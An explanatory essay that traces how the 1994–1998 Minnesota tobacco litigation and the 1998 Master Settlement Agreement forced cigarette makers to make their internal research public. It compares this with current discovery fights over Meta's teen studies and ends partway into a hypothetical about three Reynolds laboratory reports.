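# The 1998 Tobacco Settlement as a Precedent for Making Companies Disclose Their Internal Research

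## How internal company research becomes public through a lawsuit

In November 1998 the largest cigarette makers in the United States, Philip Morris, R. J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five US territories. Duke University Libraries' *Master Settlement Agreement, 1998* calls the deal the largest civil settlement in the country's history. The states' attorneys general, who can sue companies on the public's behalf, had sought to recover what the states had spent treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay the states every year in perpetuity. *A Complex Achievement*, a history of the agreement, puts the first estimate of those payments at $206 billion through 2025. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoons in advertising and a good deal of other marketing. Florida, Minnesota, Mississippi and Texas had already settled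 separately, and more than 45 tobacco companies eventually joined the main agreement, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

The settlement required the tobacco companies to post on public websites the files they had handed over in the states' lawsuits. Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement* puts the number at many millions. The files included internal research, meaning the studies, experiments, surveys and data analyses that a company does on its own products and does not publish.

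The public release of such material was unusual. In most American lawsuits, many lawyers see a company's internal research, but it does not become public.

### The usual path of an internal study

One example is MYST, a study of teenage users by Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram. Since 2022, one federal judge in California has handled a large group of lawsuits over harm to young users of social media. This arrangement is called multidistrict litigation, in which many similar federal cases go to one judge for the stages before trial. State attorneys general are among those suing Meta there.

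MYST came out of Meta's files through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The plaintiffs send numbered requests, and by March 2025 the states had sent Meta at least 102. The two sides took their dispute over number 102 to a magistrate judge in the *Joint Letter Brief on Meta's Response to State Attorneys Generals' Request* (2025). They also argue over how far back the requests can go, because the company doesn't have to hand over studies from before the agreed period. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2025) reports that a court let plaintiffs request TikTok files dating back to January 2016, about a year before the app launched. Meta offered 2015 as its general start date.

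Before a company hands over its documents, the court usually enters a protective order limiting who may see them. Under the federal rule, a judge may for good cause protect "a trade secret or other confidential research, development, or commercial information" (quoted in Federal Bar Association, 2019). A typical order, in *Jestings et al v. Christensen et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Vermont, 2016), restricted confidential papers to the parties, their lawyers and experts, and a few employees and clerical staff, and barred any use outside that lawsuit.

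Both sides often ask for a protective order together, including when public officials are suing. When New Hampshire sued 3M, DuPont and related companies, the state joined them in New Hampshire Superior Court's *Proposed Protective Order* (2021), whose stated aim was partly to "enable the flow of discovery material". Okun and Butland (2018), writing for defence lawyers, observe that a company with a protective order is less likely to resist a request, even an overbroad one. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, says that overbroad orders may have become the norm, and points out that a judge must find good cause even when both parties have agreed. Some judges do consider this. In May 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) weighed public against private interests before it approved an agreed order in another multidistrict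 litigation. Because companies resist requests less when an order keeps their documents secret, plaintiffs' lawyers see more of a company's research than they otherwise would, and the public sees less.

At this point, an outsider generally cannot get the study just by asking for it. In *Case Law on Entering Protective Orders, Entering Sealing Orders*, a survey for the federal judiciary's rules committee, Kuperman (2010) found recent decisions stressing that the public has no right of access to discovery material that nobody has filed with a court. The American Association for Justice, by contrast, considers discovery documents presumptively public. Some older cases presumed this too, but one ruling in Kuperman's survey holds that the presumption lapsed once the federal rules stopped requiring parties to file everything they exchange. A party may publish what it receives unless a protective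 order forbids it, so companies have good reason to insist on one.

Once a lawyer attaches the study to a motion, it becomes part of the court file, and the company must ask the judge to seal it, which means keeping it out of the public record. Judges are much stricter at this stage. They presume that the public should have access and often demand compelling reasons for sealing. Embarrassment alone is not enough. In one opinion that Kuperman quotes, the federal appeals court in Boston remarked that "sealing orders are not like party favors". Many filings therefore exist in two versions, a complete one for the judge and one with passages blacked out for the public. The letter about request 102, for example, carries the label "public redacted".

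The public gets the most access to a company's internal documents at trial. In *Poliquin v. Garden Way* (1993), the federal appeals court in Boston held that the ordinary good cause that justifies a protective order is not enough by itself to keep a document secret once a party has introduced it at trial. The court kept this distinction between private discovery and public trial while conceding that it might be somewhat arbitrary.

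Few studies get that far, since nearly all civil cases settle. The protective order stays in force after a settlement, and Okun and Butland note that it typically calls for the return or destruction of every confidential document. The order in *Garden Way*, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit (1993) describes it, gave the parties 90 days after the case ended to destroy the material and required counsel to certify that they had done so. A federal court in Missouri offers lawyers a similar form order, reproduced in JD Supra's *Whose Data Is It Anyway?*, which exempts documents that a party has already offered in evidence. Once the other copies of a study have been returned or destroyed, only the company still has one.

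A judge can loosen a protective order even after judgment. Kuperman's survey includes an early tobacco example, *Public Citizen v. Liggett Group* (1988), in which the Boston court upheld a judge's power to change an order so that lawyers could make certain documents public. The original reasons for secrecy no longer applied, and the public interest favoured release. This remedy depends on someone knowing the documents are worth requesting and on copies still existing outside the company. A disclosure term, a provision in a settlement or order that requires a company to make its documents public, avoids both problems because it takes effect before the files go back to the company.

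### What a company may withhold

Attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyer made to obtain legal advice. If a research manager emails the company's lawyer to ask whether a survey creates legal risk, the privilege covers the email but not the survey. A related protection covers work product, which is material lawyers prepare for a lawsuit, such as a memo ranking the company's studies by how much each would hurt at trial. Under the crime-fraud exception, the company loses the privilege if it used legal advice to further a crime or fraud. For example, a company that asks its lawyer how to shred a study it has a duty to preserve cannot keep that conversation secret.

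These boundaries are hard to draw when lawyers comment on research while the researchers are still writing it. Two courts have reviewed the same four Meta documents on this point and reached different conclusions.

In the documents, which date from November 2022 to July 2023, Meta researchers discuss what the company's lawyers had told them about studies of teenagers. Meta gave the documents to the District of Columbia in a separate lawsuit and then reclaimed them as privileged, but Judge Yvonne Williams rejected that claim in October 2025. According to the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, the lawyers advised researchers to "remove", "block" or "limit" parts of their work while Meta was already facing the federal litigation over the same subject. Two of the documents concerned passages that showed Meta knew about teenagers'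 developmental vulnerability. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice meant to obscure its liability. She applied the crime-fraud exception to privilege, which in D.C. also covers other serious misconduct.

Probable cause is a low bar, and Williams wrote that she was not deciding whether Meta had actually done this. Meta replied that nobody had deleted or destroyed any research findings, as Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules* reported. In July 2026 the D.C. Court of Appeals let the ruling stand, holding only that Williams had made no "clear and indisputable" error, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, had urged the court to reverse her.

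The federal magistrate judge in California declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, as Field (2026) reported in January in *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains the reasoning in the opinion, which he dates to June. The magistrate judge accepted that advice to destroy evidence could fall outside the privilege, but he saw no destruction here. Meta had already produced seven versions of MYST and confirmed that it still held the drafts from before the lawyers' advice, so anyone could compare the drafts to see what had changed. He therefore left the lawyers' advice privileged and ordered Meta to hand over the earlier drafts, warning that his ruling would lose its basis if they turned out not to exist.

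A reader who mainly wants the research loses less from the California result than it seems, because the plaintiffs still get the text before and after the edits. They don't get the evidence of why a passage changed, which matters a great deal if they are trying to prove concealment.

### Contract, consent judgment, litigated order

A duty to publish can come from a private contract, a consent judgment or a litigated order. If a company breaks a contract, the other side has to sue and win before a judge orders anything. A consent judgment is a settlement that a court enters as its own order, so the court can enforce it directly if the company disobeys. A court imposes a litigated order after deciding the case against the defendant, whether or not the defendant agrees. The cigarette makers also came under a litigated order in 2006, when the federal government won a racketeering judgment against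 them. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library, that case obliged them to publish documents from smoking-and-health litigation until 2021.

The *Master Settlement Agreement* (1998) describes itself as a "binding contractual obligation". Each state had to submit it to one of its own courts for approval, together with a consent decree based on a model attached to the agreement. The model decree forbids the companies to target young people, use cartoons in advertising, conspire with one another to suppress research, or misrepresent the health effects of tobacco. The duty to publish documents appears only in the contract, which the court approves as a whole and keeps the power to enforce.

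Because the document duty was not in the consent judgment, enforcing it took an extra step. If a company had taken its document website down, a state would normally have had to give 30 days' notice and then ask its court for an order to comply. The state could seek fines or contempt only if the company ignored that order. For a breach of the consent judgment, the state could seek those penalties without first getting another order. The extra step is more a nuisance than a serious weakness, but anyone drafting a similar term today could avoid it by writing the document duty into the judgment.

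The agreement also gave the states something a court order might not have, a waiver of any claim by the companies that performing the contract would violate the state or federal constitution. The National Association of Attorneys General says that the contract's requirements are therefore not open to constitutional defences, and that in some ways they are broader than the powers of the Food and Drug Administration, which has regulated tobacco since 2009. The drawback is that a company whose consent is needed can bargain, and it will bargain hardest over the documents that worry it most. Plaintiffs who seek a court order instead can ask for those documents without the company's consent, but they must first win the case and then preserve the order on appeal.

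### What "precedent" means here

In law, a precedent is a past ruling that guides later courts, and a binding precedent is one that a court must follow. A ruling binds only a limited set of courts. The California magistrate judge, for example, treated the D.C. rulings as persuasive at best, even though they concerned the same four documents from the same company.

The 1998 agreement has less force than a court ruling, because no court decided the states' claims. The model judgment records that the judge enters it before any testimony and without finding that anyone broke the law. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and the parties agreed that nobody would offer the agreement as evidence in an unrelated case. One clause lets later settlements change the agreement's terms, but it applies only to tobacco manufacturers. The agreement does not require a judge to give future plaintiffs a disclosure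 term like the one the states got, or require any company outside the tobacco industry to release documents.

The 1998 tobacco settlement is a precedent for requiring disclosure in the everyday sense that it has been done before. Lawyers can copy its wording and fill its gaps. In settlement talks, an attorney general can point out that an entire industry once accepted such a requirement, and the company can answer that its products, research and chances at trial are nothing like the cigarette makers'.

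How good that answer is depends on whether plaintiffs can obtain this kind of disclosure from social media and AI companies, either by agreement or by winning in court, and whether those companies' internal studies would be as useful to researchers, courts and regulators as the tobacco files were.

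## 1994 to 1998: Minnesota obtains the tobacco companies' files

Smokers began suing American cigarette makers in 1954, but by 1994 the companies had paid them nothing and had kept most of their internal research out of court. Roberta Walburn, one of the lawyers who represented Minnesota, counts about 1.7 million pages that plaintiffs obtained in the injury suits of the 1980s, and virtually none in those of the three decades before (*The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, 1999).

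Plaintiffs who pressed for more tended to run out of money. A lawyer for R. J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company had won by making the other side spend all of its money, not by spending all of its own. The memo appears in Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton (1999), *Decades of Deceit*, a detailed and openly partisan history of the Minnesota case by three of the state's lawyers. In 1992, a federal judge in New Jersey found enough evidence of fraud to override the companies' claims of privilege. An appeals court set aside his ruling on procedural grounds and removed him from the case. After ten years of litigation, the plaintiffs' law firm asked to withdraw.

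In 1994 Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for Brown & Williamson, leaked about 4,000 pages of documents from that company and its British affiliates. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to them. The documents contained evidence that industry lawyers had encouraged research that kept the link between smoking and disease in doubt, and had suppressed research that confirmed it.

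In March 1997, Liggett, the smallest of the cigarette makers in the case, settled with Minnesota and gave up its claims of privilege. It was also the only one to acknowledge publicly that smoking causes disease and is addictive. The other companies objected to the release of about 2,400 Liggett documents, arguing that the privilege was partly theirs and that Liggett could not waive it alone. By then Minnesota had been fighting over documents for more than two years.

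### The requests, the indexes and the depositories

Minnesota's attorney general, Hubert Humphrey III, and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued in August 1994, in a state court in St. Paul. They eventually sought $1.77 billion in damages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco's Files Opened for Trial Use*. Many lawyers thought that the New Jersey papers and the Williams leak had made further discovery pointless. The companies offered to hand over only what they had already produced in other cases, but the state refused and obtained far more. Brown & Williamson had produced 1,350 pages before 1994 and produced more than four million in Minnesota. Philip Morris went from about 140,000 pages to more than six million.

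The companies objected to almost every request. Their lawyers said they did not know what the state meant by "smoking and health", "addictive" or "document destruction policies". Philip Morris did not search the files of its foreign affiliates, although it had done some of its most important health research at a laboratory in Cologne. The state had found a handwritten note in the files of Thomas Osdene, a former Philip Morris research director. It contained instructions to ship documents to Cologne and a promise to destroy important letters sent to his home. Osdene invoked his right against self-incrimination when the state's lawyers asked him about it. In March 1997 Judge Kenneth Fitzpatrick ordered Philip Morris to produce the affiliates' documents and called its failure to search for them "an egregious attempt to hide information".

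The state got the most help in searching the files from databases of smoking and health documents that the companies' lawyers had built for their own use during the lawsuits of the 1980s. Reynolds said it had spent $90 million building its own. In March 1995, Fitzpatrick ordered the parties to produce any index they had. The companies first denied having any that fitted the order, then argued that the databases were protected as work product.

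Fitzpatrick looked at samples and divided the information in the databases into two categories. The companies could black out anything that revealed a lawyer's opinion, but they had to hand over identifying facts such as a document's date, author, recipients and title. He reasoned that a list of millions of documents would not reveal a lawyer's strategy the way a selection of a few might. He also found that the state could not reasonably build a substitute. Five lawyers each reading a page a minute, twelve hours a day, would need nine years to read nine million pages, the estimate at the time of what the companies might produce. The companies appealed as far as the US Supreme Court, lost, and delivered the indexes in June 1996, after sixteen months and eight orders on the subject.

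The documents went to two depositories. Fitzpatrick ordered one set up near the Minneapolis airport, and the other, in Guildford, England, held the files of British American Tobacco and its related companies. *Filtered or Unfiltered Information* (Weigum and Ravnitzky, 1999) reports 26 million pages in Minneapolis and seven million in Guildford, while the state's lawyers put the total at about 35 million. Much of the material was useless, including thousands of pages on beetles that eat tobacco. Walburn's team read the papers page by page and copied one or two per cent of the Minneapolis collection. These copies became the Minnesota Select Set, which has about 380,000 pages according to the CDC's *About the Minnesota Select Set*. Fewer than 1,000 of the documents became trial exhibits.

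### Research that went through lawyers

The companies withheld about 230,000 documents, more than a million pages, as privileged. A party that withholds a document has to list it in a log and give the reason. The state's lawyers worked out from the logs that Reynolds was claiming privilege for more than 19,000 documents about scientific research on smoking and health, roughly 40 per cent of all its claims. Reynolds described thousands of them only with a phrase such as "scientific research".

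The arrangement went back to 1954, when the main companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in newspapers across the country. They promised to support research into smoking and health under the guidance of independent scientists. The body they set up for this, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, had a scientific board that awarded grants, but industry lawyers selected a separate group of "special projects". According to a document from Liggett's files, a proposal became a council special project if the council's scientific director liked it and a lawyers' special project if he did not. The companies meant to publish the results of the council's projects, and they claimed privilege over the lawyers' projects. In 1978 a senior figure at the council suggested renaming it the "Council for Legally Permitted Tobacco Research".

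Inside the companies, scientists' reports also went through lawyers on their way to the files. Reynolds claimed privilege for more than 2,500 reports by one scientist, Frank Colby, arguing that he had written them as a consultant to the legal department. At Colby's deposition, his sworn testimony before trial, one of the state's lawyers suggested that he had really done the analysis for the whole company. Colby answered that it was "channeled through the lawyers".

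Minnesota argued that a study is not legal advice and does not become legal advice when a scientist sends a copy to a lawyer. It also argued that the crime-fraud exception applied because the companies had promised the public honest research and then used their lawyers to hide what they found. Under that exception, the state argued, even genuine legal advice had lost its protection if it furthered the scheme.

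On 9 May 1997 Fitzpatrick accepted both arguments in principle. He found a prima facie case of fraud, meaning evidence strong enough to stand unless the companies rebutted it. He wrote that a manufacturer has a duty to research its product's dangers and warn customers, and that the companies should not be able to advertise the research that suited them while claiming privilege for the rest.

### Sorting 230,000 documents

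Fitzpatrick still had to decide which documents the ruling covered. He calculated that spending five minutes on each would take 12,500 hours, or more than six years of a lawyer's full-time work. The companies wanted an individual ruling on every document and proposed starting with about twenty, but he chose to rule by category. The companies declined to suggest categories, so he adopted the state's list of fourteen, and the companies then sorted their own documents into them.

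Mark Gehan, a special master (a lawyer whom the judge appoints to handle part of a case), reviewed the documents. He read a random sample from each category, along with documents that either side picked out. The companies could argue to him in private, call witnesses and rebut the fraud findings. He started with the Liggett papers and recommended releasing 834 of them, and Fitzpatrick ordered their release in December 1997. A congressional committee had subpoenaed these papers, and its chairman, Representative Thomas Bliley, put most of them on the internet.

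Gehan reported on the other companies' documents on 10 February 1998, three weeks after the trial had opened. He upheld the privilege claims for ten of the fourteen categories. The four that he recommended for release covered:

- documents that other courts had already found unprotected, or that the state's lawyers had singled out for him
- scientific research on smoking and health
- the special projects
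- the drafting of the companies' public statements

He also found it probable that the companies had agreed among themselves to avoid or cut back research on smoking and health. The categories on young people, advertising, cigarette design and document destruction stayed closed.

Fitzpatrick adopted the report on 7 March. The Minnesota Court of Appeals refused to intervene on 17 March. The state's supreme court also refused ten days later, calling a review of each document "an impossibility" in practice, but it did not rule on whether the category method was proper. The US Supreme Court turned down the companies' last request on 6 April, and the companies handed over the documents eleven weeks into the trial.

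The most reliable breakdown of the documents is in Chief Judge Toussaint's later appeal ruling, *State Ex Rel. Humphrey v. Philip Morris Inc.* (2000). About 37,000 came from the American companies and about 2,000 from the British ones. Congress subpoenaed only the American documents and posted all but 39 of them online. Accounts of the case usually give the combined figure of 39,000 and often say, wrongly, that Congress released them all. Congress also posted 1,114 documents from American Tobacco, whose privilege claims Fitzpatrick had separately struck out as punishment for defying orders to produce research and advertising documents.

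The obvious objection is that no judge or special master read most of the documents before the companies had to give them up. McDermott, in an article published by the Sedona Conference, a legal research group, sees the tobacco cases as a sustained attack on privilege and work product. He quotes the Supreme Court's old warning that lawyers will serve clients badly if opponents can read their work. The companies' later behaviour weakens the objection but does not remove it. After reviewing the 37,000 American documents again for another lawsuit, they told the appeals court that they still claimed privilege for only about 25,000, so they had withheld some 12,000 that they no longer thought worth defending. The other 25,000 became public anyway, and for most of them the only check was a review of a sample from the same category.

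Plaintiffs obtained far fewer documents when each one was reviewed individually. In Florida's suit, the state picked twenty documents for inspection. The companies withdrew their privilege claims on seven, and the special master found that the crime-fraud exception covered eight of the rest (Young, 1999, *A Survey Of Recent Developments In The Law*).

### What the companies knew and what they said

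The jury saw the new papers while the companies were presenting their defence. McCallum (1998) reported for Minnesota Public Radio, in *STATE'S CASE...more secret docs presented in court*, that the state's lead lawyer, Michael Ciresi, introduced so many over the companies' objections that a first-time visitor might have thought the state was still calling its own witnesses. However, the state had obtained many of the most useful studies through ordinary discovery.

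One of the files was a Reynolds study from the early 1970s of why sales of Marlboro, a Philip Morris brand, were rising so fast. Reynolds analysed the smoke. When smoke is fairly acidic, below a pH of about 6, nearly all the nicotine is chemically bound and the smoker absorbs it slowly. As the pH rises, more of the nicotine becomes "free", and the smoker absorbs it quickly and feels more of a kick. Reynolds found that Marlboro's smoke had a consistently higher pH than its own brands, and therefore more free nicotine. It concluded in 1973 that Philip Morris had done this deliberately, and began a programme to match it. The same year, Reynolds staff discussed changing the pH of its cigarettes to win "a larger segment of the youth market".

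At the trial, industry witnesses testified that the companies did not manipulate nicotine. Ten years earlier their trade association, the Tobacco Institute, had responded to a government report on nicotine by saying that claims of addiction "contradict common sense". Reynolds's study of Marlboro shows that Reynolds understood how to make nicotine act faster and set out to do so. It is weaker evidence about Philip Morris, whose intentions Reynolds could only infer.

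The state used a 1958 report as evidence on cancer. Three British scientists, at least one of them from British American Tobacco, had visited the American companies to find out whether people there accepted that smoking caused lung cancer. They reported that everyone they met accepted it except one scientist, who had no formal tie to any company. Two years later, in a Louisiana smoker's lawsuit, the companies persuaded a jury that nobody had proved the link. In 1998 the head of Philip Morris, Geoffrey Bible, testified that he did not know whether anyone had died from smoking.

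Reynolds had also run its own experiments. In 1967 it opened a laboratory, known as the "mouse house", where animals inhaled smoke, and early results showed emphysema throughout the lungs of mice. It closed the laboratory in 1970 and dismissed 26 scientists. Reynolds told Gehan that the reasons were commercial. But according to a British American Tobacco memo from the time, Reynolds closed it because the president of Philip Morris had complained that the work broke an unwritten agreement among the American companies not to do biological research in-house.

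Some of the papers that the companies had fought hardest to withhold were less dramatic. One was a 1955 report titled "Lung Cancer - Smoking Studies", which Reynolds had described in its log as a scientist's report to assist "in the rendering of legal advice". In it, Alan Rodgman summarised other people's research, including a finding that people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day had about fifty times a nonsmoker's risk of lung cancer. Ciresi and colleagues concede that such reports look fairly innocuous now. They mattered as proof of what Reynolds knew in the 1950s, when it publicly maintained that cigarettes were not injurious to health.

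The companies complained that the state had picked out the incriminating papers and ignored the rest. That is a fair concern when a few hundred exhibits are chosen from 33 million pages. But the companies had the whole archive too, and Gehan noted that they had offered nothing from it to show that the selection was unrepresentative. Some documents were also weaker evidence than they seemed. In a 1969 memo, Senkus, a Reynolds research manager, discussed removing reports from the files to help the company in lawsuits, or having their authors rewrite the objectionable parts. The Minnesota Daily reported that on the day the memo came up in court, nothing in evidence suggested that anyone had removed a report.

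### The settlement of 8 May 1998

The case settled just before the jury was to begin deliberating. The companies agreed to pay the state and Blue Cross more than $6.5 billion, according to MPR News' *Minnesota's landmark tobacco settlement is 20 years old* (2018), and said they had been unable to get a fair trial. Humphrey had opposed a $368 billion national deal that some forty other attorneys general accepted in 1997. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tobacco Foes Win a Vast Memo Arsenal* reported at the time that getting the documents out was one of his main reasons for waiting.

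The settlement required the companies to keep both depositories open to the public for ten years. If they released documents in any other American lawsuit over smoking and health, they had to send them to Minneapolis within thirty days. After ten years the unprivileged records were to go to the Minnesota Historical Society. The settlement also lifted the protective orders on some documents and let the state ask the judge to lift them on others. These duties were part of a consent judgment, unlike the document duty in the national agreement six months later.

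Under the terms, the documents in the ten closed categories stayed secret, and the companies began taking them out of the depository. Weigum and Ravnitzky count 211,000 of them, including the privileged papers on marketing to young people.

The public also had trouble finding documents. Visitors to the Minneapolis depository had to use a basic index that the companies had compiled for their opponents, in which many titles were blank or too vague to help. Finding documents on lung cancer took at least fifteen searches, and the reader then had to ask for the right boxes. The detailed indexes that the state had won in 1996 would have made this far easier, but the protective order still covered them.

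### The appeal over the protective orders

The state asked Fitzpatrick to release those indexes and the remaining disputed documents, and he agreed on 25 November 1998. The companies appealed. They argued that he had applied the wrong legal test, that the indexes were still their lawyers' work product, and that nobody could fairly remove a document's privilege without reading it. They also said that publishing the material took their property without compensation, which the state and federal constitutions forbid.

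The Minnesota Court of Appeals rejected all of this in February 2000. No appeals court in the state had yet decided when a judge may loosen a protective order after a case ends. Some federal courts require extraordinary circumstances or a compelling need. Toussaint and his colleagues preferred a more flexible test in which the judge weighs everything relevant, and they found that nearly everything favoured release:

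- The original order was very broad. It had let the companies mark documents as confidential themselves, and had warned them that the judge might change it later.
- The companies had not relied on the order. They had handed over documents only after repeated defeats in court.
- They did not identify any trade secret or specific commercial harm at stake.
- Other litigants would otherwise have to repeat the same discovery at great expense.
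- The federal government had told the court that the indexes would help its agencies study tobacco and health.

The court found nothing left to decide about the papers that Congress had already put online. It held that the category method had been fair because the companies had sorted the documents themselves and had almost unlimited chances to argue. On the property claim, it reasoned that lawyers had made the indexes for litigation, not for the cigarette business. It added that treating the documents tainted by fraud as business information would mean ruling that fraud was part of the tobacco business, which it declined to do. The state's supreme court refused to review the decision that April, according to the heading of the opinion in *State of Minnesota v. Philip Morris Incorporated*.

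The point about reliance limits how much the ruling helps plaintiffs elsewhere. A company that promptly hands over its research because a protective order promises secrecy has a better case for keeping it secret than the cigarette makers had. Their resistance delayed the release of the files for years, but it also weakened their argument for secrecy.

### Why one state's case mattered so much

Minnesota obtained most of the 33 million pages through pretrial discovery, and a state that settled on the eve of trial might have obtained them too. But when the other attorneys general accepted the national deal in June 1997, Minnesota had a provisional fraud ruling and none of the 39,000 privileged research documents. It received them only because it was still in court in April 1998. The settlement that opened the depositories came in May, when the companies were facing a jury that had seen some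 of the contents.

Other states used the files Minnesota obtained. Mississippi, Florida and Texas settled before their cases reached a jury, and Walburn says every state then suing had a copy of the Minnesota Select Set. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Tobacco Collections* describes those papers as the foundation of the litigation that led to the national agreement. Weigum and Ravnitzky found in 1999 that discovery in cases outside Minnesota had added no significant documents.

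## November 1998: what the Master Settlement Agreement required companies to disclose

The national agreement, signed on 23 November 1998, moved disclosure from two warehouses to the internet. Its rules on documents fill ten clauses, about five of the *Master Settlement Agreement*'s 147 pages. Exhibits list the lawsuits concerned and describe how the websites had to work. Nearly all of these rules apply to papers that a company had handed over in a lawsuit or would hand over in a later one. The companies did not have to search their laboratories' files and publish what they found.

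### Who had to publish, and who could enforce it

The disclosure clauses applied to Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard, and to three bodies the industry had set up: the Council for Tobacco Research, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research. They did not cover Liggett or a smaller company, Commonwealth Brands, although both signed the agreement. They also did not cover British American Tobacco, whose files were in the Guildford depository. Japan Tobacco was not part of the agreement, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* counts the resulting lack of transparency among that company's advantages over its rivals.

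Each of the four manufacturers paid for its own website and index. They split the cost of the industry bodies' documents according to market share.

Only the states and the companies could enforce the agreement. A researcher who noticed that a document was missing had to persuade an attorney general to act. Nobody had the job of checking that the websites were complete. The agreement created an independent auditor, but only to calculate the payments.

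The disclosure clauses also had weaker legal protection than the payments. If a court had struck down the clauses, the two sides would have had to negotiate a replacement and then try mediation. If both failed, the rest of the agreement would have stayed in force. But if a court had struck down the payments or the states' release of their claims, and the parties could not agree on a substitute, the whole agreement would have ended in the states affected.

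### Protective orders and disputed documents

Clause (a) required the companies to support any application to lift protective orders in the states' own lawsuits. The requirement covered documents, indexes and privilege logs that a state already had, unless the company claimed privilege, trade secret or business confidentiality for them. It did not cover papers whose release would invade someone's privacy or break a contract with a third party.

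Clause (b) covered documents that were still in dispute. If a court had rejected a claim of privilege or trade secrecy before 17 September 1998, or a court officer had recommended rejecting it, the state had 45 days after its settlement became final to ask that court to make the document public. The companies could oppose the request. They gave up only the procedural arguments that the settlement had ended the court's power over the case and that the state no longer had standing to ask. The agreement set out no procedure for claims that nobody had ruled on before 17 September.

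### What had to go online

The four companies already ran document websites, which the public could reach through a shared address, TobaccoResolution.com. Clause (c) required them to keep these sites, and everything already on them, online until 30 June 2010.

Clause (d) gave the companies and the industry bodies 180 days, until 22 May 1999, to add three sets of material. The lists of cases are in the California Attorney General's *Exhibits A-U* (1998).

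- **State lawsuits:** every document they had produced in the attorneys general's cases. This included the cases in Minnesota, Mississippi, Florida and Texas, although those states were not parties to the agreement.
- **Older disputes:** every document they could identify as having produced, with transcripts of their depositions, in several other matters. Among these were Philip Morris's suit against the broadcaster ABC, Brown & Williamson's suit against CBS, and a series of Federal Trade Commission investigations into cigarette advertising. Each company made its own "reasonable inquiry" into what it had produced.
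- **Trial exhibits:** every document they had produced that the plaintiffs had listed as an exhibit in certain cases. Since the state lawsuits were already covered in full, this mainly added papers from a private suit in Dade County, Florida.

The documents on Washington State's list of trial exhibits had priority, as did those from Oklahoma, where a court had made the companies re-examine their privilege claims and they had withdrawn some. The 180 days started at the signing, so the public did not have to wait for dozens of state courts to approve the deal.

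Clause (e) required the companies and industry bodies to put online, within 45 days, copies of any documents they produced in a smoking-and-health case in any American civil court. They also had to record in the index which case the documents came from and when they were posted. This duty applied from 24 October 1998 until 30 June 2010. As a result, a smoker's lawyer who obtained new documents in a private lawsuit could enlarge the public collection without any state having to act.

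Under clause (g), oversized papers and recordings did not have to go online. The companies sent copies to the Minneapolis depository instead.

### The index and the copy for the states

The national agreement was meant to improve on the poor index that visitors to the Minneapolis document depository had struggled with. It required each website to have a searchable index, using AltaVista, a leading search engine of the time, or a comparable one. The index had to contain the information in the indexes the companies had already given the attorneys general, plus up to 29 further fields. These included a document's date, title, type and page count, the brand it concerned, and the people and organisations that wrote it, received it, were copied on it or were mentioned in it.

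With such an index, a reader could look up everything a particular scientist had written or received. But the companies had to fill in the extra fields only where the information already existed in electronic form, and they had to supply only page images, not searchable text. A search for "emphysema" would therefore miss a report if the word appeared in its results section but not in its title or another index field.

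The companies had 90 days to send the National Association of Attorneys General a plan for this work. The association could hire a computer consultant for up to two years, at a cost to the companies of up to $100,000. The consultant could ask public health groups and other users what they needed, but could only make recommendations.

The most useful provision in the long term is at the end of the exhibit on the index. It required each company and industry body to give the association an electronic copy of its document images and index, and to promise not to object if anyone reproduced or distributed them. The companies could close their websites in 2010 but could not withdraw the copies, and a university library was able to build a permanent archive. However, the copy had to include only the documents already online and those due by May 1999. It did not have to include papers from later lawsuits.

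### The files of the industry bodies

The agreement also shut down the three industry bodies. The Council for Tobacco Research closed under a plan it had already negotiated with New York's attorney general, and the companies promised not to recreate it in any form. The Center for Indoor Air Research had to close within 45 days of the settlement's final approval. Before the closures, the companies had to direct all three bodies to preserve records on the issues raised in smoking lawsuits.

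The Tobacco Institute had the broadest disclosure duty in the agreement. It had to give the state of New York copies of, or access to, every document it possessed, whether or not anyone had requested them in a lawsuit. It could withhold privileged documents but had to hand over its log of them and swear that it had made everything else available. New York's privacy law still applied. The Institute had to post online only the documents it had produced in litigation.

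### What the companies could keep back

Under clause (f), a company did not have to publish anything that "it continues to claim" was privileged, a trade secret or confidential business information. No judge had to agree with the claim. The clause also let companies withhold documents to protect personal privacy or other firms' contract rights.

Researchers later ran into these limits. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke* examines how the industry tried to shape a scientific review of less harmful tobacco products. The companies were still withholding drafts of the presentations that Philip Morris, Reynolds and Brown & Williamson gave to the reviewers.

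Clause (f) also exempted any document under a protective order or seal. This weakened the duty to post documents from later lawsuits, since a routine protective order could keep them offline for as long as it lasted. The companies had promised to support lifting the old orders in the states' cases, but not future orders.

A study that no plaintiff ever obtained stayed private, however important it was. The agreement also did not require the companies to do new research. It barred them from conspiring with one another to suppress research on smoking and health, but a company could still abandon a study on its own. Reynolds's closure of its mouse laboratory would have broken this rule only if Reynolds was honouring an agreement with its rivals, as the British American Tobacco memo alleged.

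The companies did not have to explain what they published. They did not have to provide summaries, a key to code names or a guide to which of several drafts was final, or to supply data in a form others could reanalyse. If a report contained a table of smoke measurements, the public got an image of it, and anyone who wanted to check the averages had to type in the numbers.

The settlement gave attorneys general more access to company information than it gave the public. For seven years after the settlement became final in a state, its attorney general could inspect a company's unprivileged records and interview its staff if the state had reasonable cause to suspect a breach and gave at least ten business days' notice. The state had to keep what it learned confidential and could use it only to enforce the settlement or the criminal law.

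### Three laboratory reports

Suppose that Reynolds had three reports on how cigarette smoke affects the lungs of mice.

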